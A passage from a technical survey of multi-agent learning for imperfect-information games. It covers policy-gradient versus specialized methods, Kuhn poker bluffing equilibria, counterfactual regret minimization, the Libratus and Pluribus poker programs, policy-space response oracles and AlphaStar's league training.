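Magnetic mirror descent closely resembles PPO. Both raise expected payoff and limit the size of each update, and PPO often includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness, which has much the same effect as a uniform reference. Yet for years researchers had treated PPO as a weak baseline in hidden-information games. Sokota and colleagues found that it did not reliably become less exploitable with training, but they used the default settings of the RLlib software library, which set the entropy bonus to zero.

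Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that PPO had mainly lacked good settings. To test this, they wrote software that calculates exact exploitability for five games much larger than Leduc, which has only 936 distinct decision situations:

| Game | Decision situations | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
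| Liar's dice (two five-sided dice each) | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark hex (3×3) | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex (3×3) | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

The last four are board games in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1, so an exploitability of 1 means a best response wins every game.

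They compared three ordinary policy gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four specialized ones: NFSP, policy-space response oracles, ESCHER (a neural version of regret minimization), and R-NaD (the regularized method behind a well-known Stratego program). For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They then retrained the five best combinations with ten new seeds, so that luck in the first round would not inflate the results. The two rounds took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

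None of the specialized methods outperformed the ordinary ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well, both in exploitability and when the trained programs played each other.

The gap was large for policy-space response oracles. In each of the four board games, at least half of its combinations of settings ended with an exploitability of 0.98 or more, and only about one in ten got below 0.8. In a separate check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues found an exploitability of about 0.14 for magnetic mirror descent in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. Those two figures come from training an opponent to exploit the program, and they are probably somewhat too low because the opponent may have missed weaknesses. But missed weaknesses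 would not easily explain such a large difference.

Even the best learners were far from perfect play. By comparison, discounted regret minimization, which works through the whole game and stores a separate strategy for every situation, reached an exploitability of about 0.001 or less in all four board games. Networks trained on sampled games are useful mainly when a game is too large for this method.

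Exploitability depended heavily on how much the training encouraged randomness. Across the policy gradient methods, entropy bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability, while the defaults in seven popular libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults suit a program that acts alone, which needs randomness mostly to explore. Rudolph and colleagues kept the bonus constant throughout each run. In theory this prevents convergence to an exact equilibrium, but other errors may have mattered more after 10 million steps.

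### How far the result extends

Rudolph and colleagues say that their experiments support a hypothesis but do not establish it. They tested five games, four of them similar, and one version each of NFSP and policy-space response oracles, which have dozens of variants. Performance at 10 million steps may also not predict performance after longer training, since preliminary experiments suggested that every method was still improving.

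Dark hex is also a poor test of mixing. The first player has a deterministic strategy that wins whatever the second player does, so the game has an equilibrium without randomness. It was the only game in which policy-space response oracles sometimes found an equilibrium.

The tuning may have favored the policy gradient methods. The search varied most settings from one eighth to eight times their starting values. The entropy bonus for the policy gradient methods started at 0.05, a value taken from earlier work on these kinds of games and already within the best range. NFSP started from settings chosen for Leduc. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that good settings for the specialized methods may lie outside the range they searched, and they published their software so others could look for them.

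Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD performed poorly because of its update rule, which researchers have studied much less than policy gradients, and that its moving reference was sound. Their method, NashPG, keeps the moving reference but updates the policy with PPO. It achieved similar or lower exploitability than earlier methods in Leduc, dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe. This supports Rudolph and colleagues on policy gradients, but also suggests that R-NaD's moving reference is still useful.

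*FootsiesGym* (2026) extends the comparison to a simple fighting game, where PPO with a constant entropy bonus did about as well as PPO with a bonus that changed on a schedule. The methods were tuned only by trial and error, and the paper draws no firm conclusion about which is best.

The randomness that these games require also makes learning harder. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows this with matching pennies. Suppose the first player chooses heads and the second, who can't see the choice, shows each face half the time. The first player's choice is worth zero on average, but any single game returns 1 or −1. PPO estimates the value of an action partly from what happened afterward, so its estimate contains this noise even if the program has the correct value for every situation. A program acting alone can gradually stop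 randomizing, so this source of noise fades, but at a mixed equilibrium it persists because the players must keep randomizing.

Fan and Farina's solution is to estimate the value of every action that could have come next and average those values, weighted by the actions' probabilities, instead of relying only on the action the program drew. In games small enough for exact calculation, this reduced exploitability by more than 15 percent compared with tuned versions of PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent.

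## Poker programs and how often to bluff

In poker, a bet reveals something about the player's cards, so opponents learn to fold against someone who bets only with strong cards and to call someone who bets with everything. The programs that have beaten professionals get their bluffing rates from counterfactual regret minimization, a self-play method that calculates what would have happened if a player had acted differently. The right rates are easiest to see in a game with only three cards.

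### Kuhn's three-card poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces poker to two players and three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts one unit into the pot and receives one card. The first player either bets another unit or passes. If the first player bets, the second either calls by adding a unit or folds and gives up the pot. If the first player passes, the second can also pass or bet, and after a bet the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

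Several decisions are easy. No one should call with a 1 or fold a 3. Betting with a 2 is pointless, because a 1 will fold and a 3 will call. That leaves five probabilities, which Kuhn solved for:

| Decision | Probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| First player bets with a 3 | γ, any number from 0 to 1 |
| First player bluffs with a 1 | γ/3 |
| First player passes with a 2, then calls a bet | γ/3 + 1/3 |
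| Second player bluffs with a 1 after a pass | 1/3 |
| Second player calls a bet with a 2 | 1/3 |

The second player's bluffing rate is the one at which a first player holding the 2 does equally well by calling or folding. Suppose the second player always bets a 3 after a pass and bets a 1 with probability b. Facing a bet, the first player wins 2 units by calling a 1, loses 2 by calling a 3, and loses 1 by folding. The two cards are equally likely before the bet, so weighting each by how often the second player bets it gives 2b − 2 for calling and −(1 + b) for folding. These are equal at b = 1/3. One bet in four is then a bluff, which is how often a call must win to match folding, since it risks 1 unit to win the 3 units already in the pot.

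The first player's bluffs follow the same ratio, with one bet on a 1 for every three on a 3. At γ = 0 the first player never bets in the first round, and so never bluffs. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand whatever the value of γ, a disadvantage that Kuhn attributes to having to act first.

Kuhn also shows how much simpler behavior strategies can be. The first player has 27 pure strategies, and every optimal mixture of them is a combination of 12 basic mixtures. A behavior strategy instead gives the probabilities at each decision, and a single number, γ, determines these probabilities for every optimal strategy.

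Whether optimal play requires bluffing depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. When the bet is twice the ante, the game has a value of zero and a pure equilibrium in which nobody bluffs. At that size, a bluff against a 3 loses two antes more than passing would, and a bluff against a 2 can gain at most two antes over passing.

### The cost of bluffing too little or too much

If the second player never bluffs but otherwise plays the equilibrium, the first player can fold every 2 to a bet and bet every 3, winning 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18. Never bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 1/9. If the second player always bluffs with a 1, the first player does best to pass with every 3 and call bets with every 2 and 3. This wins 1/6 per hand, so always bluffing has an exploitability of 2/9, twice as much.

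How much the first player loses by bluffing too rarely or too often depends on the rest of the strategy. Never bluffing costs nothing at γ = 0. But a first player who always bets a 3 and never bluffs loses 1/9 per hand, double the equilibrium loss, to an opponent who folds every 2. A first player who bets every 3 and every 1 loses 5/18 per hand to an opponent who calls with every 2.

At equilibrium, the second player holding a 1 after a pass loses 1 unit on average whether or not they bluff. Bluffing is still useful because it leads the first player to call some of the bets the second player makes with a 3.

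### Regret matching

Solving for indifference by hand is hopeless in a larger game. Regret matching finds the probabilities by trial and error. After every round, the player calculates what each action would have earned, subtracts what the current strategy earned on average, and adds the difference to that action's total regret. In the next round, each action's probability is its share of the positive regret:

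probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / (sum of max(R, 0) over all actions).

If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly.

For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts by playing each move one third of the time and faces an opponent who plays paper. Rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. The strategy's average payoff was 0, so the regrets are the same three numbers. The player switches entirely to scissors. If the opponent then plays rock, scissors earns −1, and the regrets rise by 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals are now 0, 2 and 1, so the next strategy is two thirds paper and one third scissors. Over many rounds, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever the opponent does.

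### Counterfactual regret minimization

Applying regret matching to complete plans would be impractical. Leduc poker has only 288 decision points once symmetries are removed, but more than 10^86 pure strategies, according to Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015). Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate regret matcher at each decision point instead. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) sets out the steps:

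1. Start with uniform probabilities everywhere.
2. At each decision point, calculate the value of every action under the current strategies. Weight each possible situation by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead there, but leave out the player's own probability of getting there.
3. Subtract the value of the current strategy at that point and add the result to the action's total regret.
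4. Use regret matching to get new probabilities.
5. Add the strategy to a running average, weighted by how often the player's own choices reach that point, and repeat.

The values in step 2 are "counterfactual" because they assume that the player was trying to reach the decision. Without this assumption, a player who had stopped making the moves that lead to a decision would hardly learn what to do there.

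In Kuhn's game, when the second player holds a 1 and the first player passes, the first player has a 2 or a 3. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the first player passes half the time, so each case has weight 1/12. Passing loses 1 in both cases, so its value is −1/6. If the second player bets, the untrained first player folds half the time and calls half the time, so the bet loses 1/2 on average and its value is −1/12. The second player's current strategy bets and passes equally often, so it is worth −1/8. Betting therefore gets a regret of +1/24 and passing gets −1/24, so the next strategy bluffs every time.

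That is far too often, but updating the regrets corrects this once the opponent adapts. Suppose that in the next iteration the first player passes as often as before but calls every bet. Bluffing is now worth −1/3 and passing is still worth −1/6. The current strategy always bluffs, so the regret for bluffing doesn't change, while the regret for passing rises by 1/6. The total regrets are now 1/24 for bluffing and 3/24 for passing, so the bluffing rate falls to one quarter.

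The current strategy may keep swinging like this, as it did in rock-paper-scissors self-play, but the average strategy settles down. Suppose that after many iterations neither player could have earned more than ε extra per iteration with any single fixed strategy. Adding the two players' bounds cancels their actual earnings, because the game is zero-sum. The most the first player can win against the second player's average strategy therefore exceeds the least the first player's average strategy can earn by at most 2ε. The value of the game lies between those two amounts, so neither average strategy can be exploited by more than 2ε. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) credits this bound to Waugh.

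*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that CFR's error after T iterations is at most proportional to 1/√T, the same rate at which fictitious play's average improved in rock-paper-scissors. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) presents a variant whose total regret stays below a constant however long it runs, so the error of its average strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The best single strategy it produces along the way also approaches equilibrium, but more slowly.

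### Limit hold'em, 2015

Bowling and colleagues used a faster version, CFR+, to solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time is played again as soon as it proves useful. It also covers the whole game in each iteration instead of sampling parts of it. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after removing symmetries. The calculation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

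The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is so small that Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved." A perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after those 61 million hands, because luck moves the result of a hand by about 5 big blinds. With exact play, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

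The strategy covers every decision, so a program that follows it only has to look up the probabilities for its cards and the betting so far, then choose an action at random according to them.

CFR+ updates one player and then the other, instead of both at once. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) points out that guarantees for simultaneous updates don't automatically apply to alternating updates. The limit hold'em result doesn't depend on such a guarantee, because Bowling and colleagues calculated the exploitability of the finished strategy directly.

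### Libratus, 2017

In no-limit hold'em, players choose their own bet sizes, and the two-player game has about 10^161 decision points. No computer could store a strategy for all of them. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus around a simplified game that leaves out most bet sizes and groups similar hands together. On the last betting round, 2.4 billion card combinations are sorted into 1.25 million groups. They solved this game in advance with a sampling version of CFR and call the resulting strategy the blueprint.

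According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), Libratus mostly used the blueprint as a lookup table for the first half of the game. From the third of the four betting rounds, it calculated a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. It picked each action at random, using the stored probabilities early in a hand and the newly calculated ones later.

A player can't safely solve the rest of a poker hand in isolation, because the right strategy depends on what the opponent could have done earlier. Libratus therefore solved a modified game in which the opponent, with each possible hand, could either play on or take a fixed payoff equal to that hand's estimated value under the blueprint. If the new strategy makes playing on no better than the payoff, the opponent gains nothing by reaching that point. In small test games, this method cut exploitability by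 more than a factor of four each time. Assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint worked better in one test game, but in another it left the program almost ten times as exploitable as no solving at all.

Libratus also randomized its bet sizes, for a reason unrelated to equilibrium. When it began solving a hand, it raised or lowered all of them by a random 0 to 8 percent so that its opponents constantly faced unfamiliar bets.

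In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialized in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Between sessions, it calculated responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often but that were missing from its blueprint, the strategy it had computed before the match.

### Pluribus, 2019

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* extended this approach to six players with Pluribus. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on a 64-core server, at an estimated rental cost of $144. Pluribus stored a compressed version in under 128 gigabytes of memory, relied on it mainly in the first betting round, and searched for a better strategy after that.

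Chess programs look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position they reach. Brown and Sandholm show why this method fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent is fixed to play each move with probability one third, every action is worth zero, so a program looking one move ahead has no reason not to play rock every time. Pluribus therefore let every player choose among four strategies for play beyond the end of its search: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy then loses value because opponents can choose a continuation that exploits it.

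Pluribus calculated what it would do with every hand it might be holding before choosing an action for its actual cards. This kept the strong and weak hands it bet with in proportion, so that a bet didn't reveal which kind it had.

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not cover six-player poker, where CFR's average strategy need not converge to an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium strategy would not protect a player from losing, since the others might be playing their parts in different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of these, and players who each choose their own will probably end up unevenly spaced.

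The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its record. Against five professionals at a time, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. That would be too few hands to separate skill from luck without a correction that uses the program's own probabilities. Brown and Sandholm knew how likely Pluribus was to take each action with each hand, so they could average over the actions it might have taken instead of counting only the ones it took. Together with a similar correction for the cards, this reduced the variance by a factor of about nine. They couldn't do the same for the humans' actions because nobody knows the humans' probabilities.

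### Dropping small probabilities

A program's calculated mix is rarely exact. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, studied two ways of cleaning it up before play. Thresholding removes every action whose probability is below some cutoff and rescales the rest. Purification always takes the most probable action, so a mix of 51 and 49 percent becomes a certainty. (Despite the name, it isn't Harsanyi's theorem.)

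Ganzfried and colleagues argue that small probabilities may be left over from unfinished training, or may fit the simplified game too closely. They give an example, here with specific numbers:

| Payoff to the row player | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the simplified game leaves out Right, the row player's equilibrium is to play Up one third of the time and Down two thirds. But in the full game the opponent always plays Right, and this mix loses 3 on average. Rounding the mix, so that the row player always plays Down, loses only 1. Ganzfried and colleagues prove that rounding can be arbitrarily beneficial in some games and arbitrarily harmful in others.

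They also compared the two approaches in 1.5 million random games. Each game had four actions per player, but the program had solved a version with only three. Against an opponent playing the full game's equilibrium, rounding helped in 17.4 percent of the games, hurt in 11.5 percent and made no difference in the rest. Their purified poker program won one of the two-player no-limit events at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

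Neither test measures the harm from being predictable, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt and most competition programs didn't either. Of the 17 entrants in 2010 that described their methods, 15 played a fixed strategy. In Kuhn's game, rounding would make the second player easy to exploit. The second player's two probabilities of one third would both become zero, and a first player who bluffed with every 1 would win 1/6 per hand, giving the rounded strategy an exploitability of 2/9.

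Hold'em players have less need to randomize their bets, because the deal is already random. A player with many equally weak possible hands can bluff a third of the time by always betting a third of those hands, and an opponent who can't see the cards faces the same odds as if the player had bluffed at random. Players in Kuhn poker have only one losing card, so they need another source of randomness, such as a coin. Even in Hold'em, though, rounding each hand's bluffing probability to zero or one separately can produce too many or too few bluffs overall.

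Brown and Sandholm found the same trade-off with Libratus. Its blueprint alone lost to their previous program by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but won by 18 after they removed low-probability actions in the last two rounds. Both results were within the margin of error. They warn that removing these actions makes a program more predictable and so more exploitable, and the full Libratus kept them in those rounds.

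Pluribus took a similar risk. When it searched, it played the strategy from the final iteration, because the average across iterations still contained some poor actions. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, acknowledge that this could make Pluribus easier to exploit, but say that the final strategy is too unpredictable for anyone to do so in practice. The professionals found no obvious weakness, though 10,000 hands gave them little time to look.

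### Exploiting a weak opponent

An equilibrium strategy profits from only some of an opponent's mistakes. In Kuhn's game, if the second player calls bets when holding a 1, the lowest card, a first player who follows the equilibrium with γ = 1 wins an average of 1/9 per hand instead of losing 1/18. But if the second player's only mistake is never to bluff, every equilibrium strategy for the first player still loses exactly 1/18 per hand on average.

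To profit from the missing bluffs, the first player has to stop calling with a 2. If the first player does this and otherwise keeps to the equilibrium with γ = 1, the first player wins 1/18, which is 1/9 better than the equilibrium. But if the second player notices and starts bluffing with every 1, the first player loses 5/18, which is 2/9 worse than the equilibrium. The change therefore improves the first player's result only if the second player still fails to bluff more than two thirds of the time.

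In larger games, finding an opponent's mistakes is also a problem. Brown and Sandholm say that existing methods for exploiting opponents need too many hands to be competitive outside small games, and that all but a restricted, conservative family of them make the player exploitable too. Pluribus never adapted to its opponents. Libratus used its opponents' bets only to choose which gaps in its own strategy to fill, and it filled them with strategies meant to be robust against any opponent.

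### New ways to find and test strategies

Researchers designed CFR and CFR+ by hand. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) instead searches for new versions with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score them. The changes affect how the program accumulates regrets and turns them into probabilities.

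*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar process to write search programs for many kinds of games, and tests them in more than 400 environments. It ranks the programs by tournament results, using methods designed to handle cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. A high rank shows that a program beats the other entrants, but a best response to it might still beat it easily.

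Replacing CFR's tables with neural networks has been difficult. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the most direct approach learns from sampled games and must weight unlikely ones very heavily, which makes the feedback too noisy for a network to learn from. ESCHER, the neural version that did poorly in their experiments, avoids those weights but gathers its data by playing uniformly at random, so it may see too few of the situations that matter. They also caution against judging such methods by Leduc poker, where a program revisits the same few situations and can learn near-exact probabilities for each. In a large game, a program has to play well in situations it has never seen.

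## StarCraft and training with a population of opponents

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time, and it is far too large for the methods that solve poker. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities. Players see only the enemy units that are in view of their own. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players after training in a population of almost 900 agents.

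A population of agents can give a learner varied opponents. It can also serve as the player, if the program picks one agent from it at random before each game. The probabilities of picking each agent are called a population mixture. AlphaStar always trained with a population, but only its first version also picked an agent from one at random for each game.

### How a self-play program forgets

When strategies beat each other in a circle, a self-play program can keep beating its latest version without improving, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. A neural network that returns to an old strategy may also have to relearn it from the beginning, because training against new opponents changes the weights that stored its old skills.

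DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* describes another way a learner can lose good strategies. The learner practices the strategies that are easier to improve and neglects the rest. The neglected strategies then look weaker than they are, so the learner abandons them.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured forgetting in a smaller version of their training setup in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). An agent trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also played against past versions. But averaged over training, the self-play agent won only 46 percent of games against the past version it did worst against, while the other agent won 71 percent. Playing against all past versions equally often also prevented most of the forgetting, at 69 percent, but the agent's rating was only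 1,143. Vinyals and colleagues explain that such an agent wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time.

### Double oracle

The double oracle method builds a population from scratch and finds the right mixture over it. McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that has to reach a goal while an opponent hides sensors to watch it. The robot has too many possible routes to list, but if it knew the probability of each sensor placement, ordinary planning software could quickly find the least exposed route. A procedure like this, which takes the opponent's mixture and returns a best response, is called an oracle.

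Each player starts with a few strategies. The method finds the equilibrium of the small game that allows only those strategies. Each player's oracle then computes a best response to the other player's equilibrium mixture, choosing from all strategies in the full game. The method adds these responses to the population and repeats until neither response improves on the player's existing strategies.

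If both players start with only rock in rock-paper-scissors, this takes three rounds:

| Population | Equilibrium within the population | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

The method had to find every action because the equilibrium uses all of them, but it saves work when the equilibrium uses only a few. If the game had 97 more actions that lost to rock, paper and scissors, the method would still stop after the same three rounds and never try the others. In one of McMahan and colleagues' examples, the opponent can choose among 32 sensor placements, and four of them account for 99 percent of the optimal mix. Their algorithms solved the robot's problem at least ten times faster than solving the whole game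 directly. These savings aren't guaranteed, though. Theorists have built games with many moves in which double oracle needs exponentially many rounds.

### Policy-space response oracles

In StarCraft, no software can calculate an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the oracle with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, works as follows:

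1. Start each player with one policy that acts at random.
2. For each player, train a new network against the other player's population. Before every training game, draw one opponent from the current mixture and keep it fixed for the whole game.
3. Add the new networks to the populations and play enough games to estimate the missing entries in the payoff table, which holds the average result of every pairing.
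4. Calculate a new mixture for each player from the table.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The opponents' weights don't change during step 2, so training the new network is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The table is manageable in two-player games, where ten policies per player give 100 pairings, but it grows exponentially with the number of players.

PSRO becomes a different method depending on how step 4 calculates the mixture. If all the probability goes to the newest policy, PSRO repeatedly trains a best response to the latest opponent, as the program did when it circled in rock-paper-scissors. Equal probabilities give fictitious play, and equilibrium probabilities give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues worried that policies trained against an exact equilibrium would be unprepared for behavior that never occurs in that equilibrium, so they gave every policy at least a small probability.

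They tested a faster version, which trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, on a laser tag game. A player scored a point for tagging the other, who lost nothing. Agents that had trained only with each other adapted to their partner's habits. When they were paired with agents from a separate but identical training run, the two players' combined score fell by 34 percent on one map and 72 percent on another. With population training, it fell by 5.5 and 15 percent.

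The evidence that the finished player needed to be a mixture was less clear. Using only the newest policy increased the loss from 5.5 to 15 percent on one map and from 8 to 27 percent on another, but reduced it from 15 to 12 percent on the third.

In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability at first fell faster than that of neural fictitious self-play, but it leveled off at a higher value. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because PSRO mixes only over whole policies, while the average network in neural fictitious self-play can learn separate probabilities for decisions late in a hand. PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents, perhaps because it had trained to exploit the policies in its population.

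### One draw per game

A population mixture is a mixed strategy in the strict sense, with trained networks in place of pure strategies. The program picks one network at random at the start of the game and uses it until the end. Each network may also randomize its own moves, but this has little benefit when the network is trained to beat a fixed mixture, because some deterministic policy is always a best response.

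This can leave a player exploitable even when its mixture is an equilibrium within its population. Suppose one game consists of ten rounds of matching pennies, and each player's population holds two networks, one that always shows heads and one that always shows tails. Drawing each with probability one half is an equilibrium within this population, because both networks then break even. But an opponent from outside the population can tell from the first round which network is playing. If the opponent wins by matching, they can show the same face as the network for the other nine rounds and win nine coins per game on average.

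More training can add networks that respond to this trick, but removing the weakness completely would take a very large population of deterministic networks. Ten rounds allow 1,024 sequences of heads and tails, and the player must produce them all equally often to be unpredictable in every round. That takes at least 1,024 deterministic networks, although a single network that gives heads a probability of one half in every round does just as well.

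The payoff table can't reveal this kind of weakness because it contains only results between members of the population. An equilibrium calculated from the table is safe against those members and any mixture of them. Researchers have to train a new opponent to find out whether the equilibrium is also safe against agents outside the population.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's training was designed to keep looking for such weaknesses. Each agent first learned to imitate people from a set of 971,000 recorded games, then improved by playing in a league of current agents and frozen copies of past ones. StarCraft players choose one of three races, called Protoss, Terran and Zerg, which have different units and buildings. The league had 12 learning agents of three types:

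- The three **main agents**, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They played 35 percent of their games by self-play and 50 percent against past members of the whole league. The other 15 percent were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters, or more self-play if there were none.
- The three **main exploiters** played only against the main agents and looked for weaknesses in them. If they won less than 20 percent of the time, half of their games were against earlier versions of the main agents, which gave them easier opponents to learn from.
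- The six **league exploiters** played against past members of the whole league and looked for strategies that none of them could beat.

An exploiter's strategy didn't have to work against every opponent. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of training time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the version trained to imitate human players, so it could look for a different weakness. League exploiters had a 25 percent chance of being reset each time the league saved a copy of them, and main agents were never reset.

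The main agents played more often against the past opponents they had most trouble beating. An agent that beats opponent B with probability w(B) meets B with probability proportional to (1 − w(B))^p, so a higher p shifts more games toward hard opponents. With p = 2, an agent that wins 90, 50 and 20 percent of its games against three opponents would meet them 1, 28 and 71 percent of the time. Without this weighting, an agent could raise its average win rate while ignoring a rare strategy that always beats it.

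In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and using both types of exploiter raised it to 1,824. In the full league, main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, which suggests that weaknesses were becoming harder to find.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's three main agents, one for each race, played 30 games each on the official server under anonymous accounts. The Protoss agent won 25 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each. Their ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 respectively, all in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The versions trained only to imitate people averaged 3,699, above 84 percent of players.

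These ratings don't measure how exploitable AlphaStar was. Its opponents didn't know whom they were facing and had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. In replays from the official server, some Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive buildings placed near the enemy base. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives exploiters particular goals to help them find such weaknesses. It reports that these exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league.

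### A mixture in January, single networks in October

The version of AlphaStar that first beat professionals was a mixture of agents from a population. DeepMind's earlier post with the same main title, *AlphaStar* (2019), announced in January that the program had beaten Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. It played only Protoss, on one map. For these matches, DeepMind drew agents without replacement from the equilibrium mixture of the league's payoff table.

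Drawing agents without replacement makes it harder for a human to apply what they learn in one game to the next, because the next agent may not have the same weakness. But it also makes the draws dependent. If a five-game match drew from only five agents, someone who knew all five could name the last one in advance. TLO and MaNa were meeting the agents for the first time, so this probably didn't help them.

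The post calls the equilibrium mixture "the least exploitable set of complementary competitors", but this holds only relative to other agents in the league. AlphaStar was also a much less familiar opponent than a human professional, and each player had only five games to test it.

By October, the player was a single network for each race. The variety in its play came from human games. During training, DeepMind often gave a main agent a summary of the strategy from a randomly chosen human game, including the first 20 buildings and units, and rewarded the agent for following it. DeepMind also penalized agents for moving away from the policy that imitated people. This is regularization toward a reference policy, as in magnetic mirror descent, except that the reference is human play. For the matches on the official server, the network received no summary and chose its own opening.

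In the smaller experiments, agents trained without human data reached a rating of 149. Starting from the imitation policy raised this to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Some of this improvement came from learning the basics of the game, since an agent acting at random would hardly ever build an effective army. But the penalty and the strategy summaries were meant to keep the agents exploring a range of human strategies after they had learned the basics.

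The January version had a list of agents with a probability for each, which researchers could read directly. The October network instead gave probabilities for each action during the game. The chance of a particular overall strategy depended on thousands of actions drawn from these probabilities, so researchers would have to estimate it from many games.

### The spinning top

The AlphaStar league needed many opponents partly because StarCraft has many strategies that beat each other in cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) propose that these cycles are most common at intermediate levels of skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or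 to lose as badly as possible.

To measure this shape, they start with a table of results between many strategies and find its equilibrium. The strategies in the equilibrium form the first layer. They then remove those strategies, find the equilibrium of the rest to get the next layer, and repeat down to the weakest strategies. Suppose an expert and a beginner can each play three styles that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, and the expert always beats the beginner. The first layer contains the expert's three styles, and the second contains the beginner's.

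Czarnecki and colleagues found the predicted shape in nine real games. They also give a theoretical reason for the wide middle. In a long game, players' moves can reveal a lot about their strategies before the result is decided. One can then construct strategies that recognize each other and win or lose in almost any pattern, including very long circles.

If this account is right, a learner needs a large population of opponents in the middle of the spinning top, where training against only a few would leave it cycling among strategies, and a smaller population near the tip. AlphaStar's league fits this picture reasonably well. Early agents favored risky attacks such as cannon rushes, which later training discarded, and the league's equilibrium gave most of its weight to recent agents. One agent created on day 20 stayed in the equilibrium for only five days before newer agents completely dominated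 it.

But the measured shape describes only the strategies included in the table. The league's equilibrium gave early agents little weight, yet human players still beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes. A hidden-information game may also require a mixed strategy at the highest level of skill, as rock-paper-scissors does. In that case, the tip can be narrow but still contain more than one strategy.

### A whole population in one network

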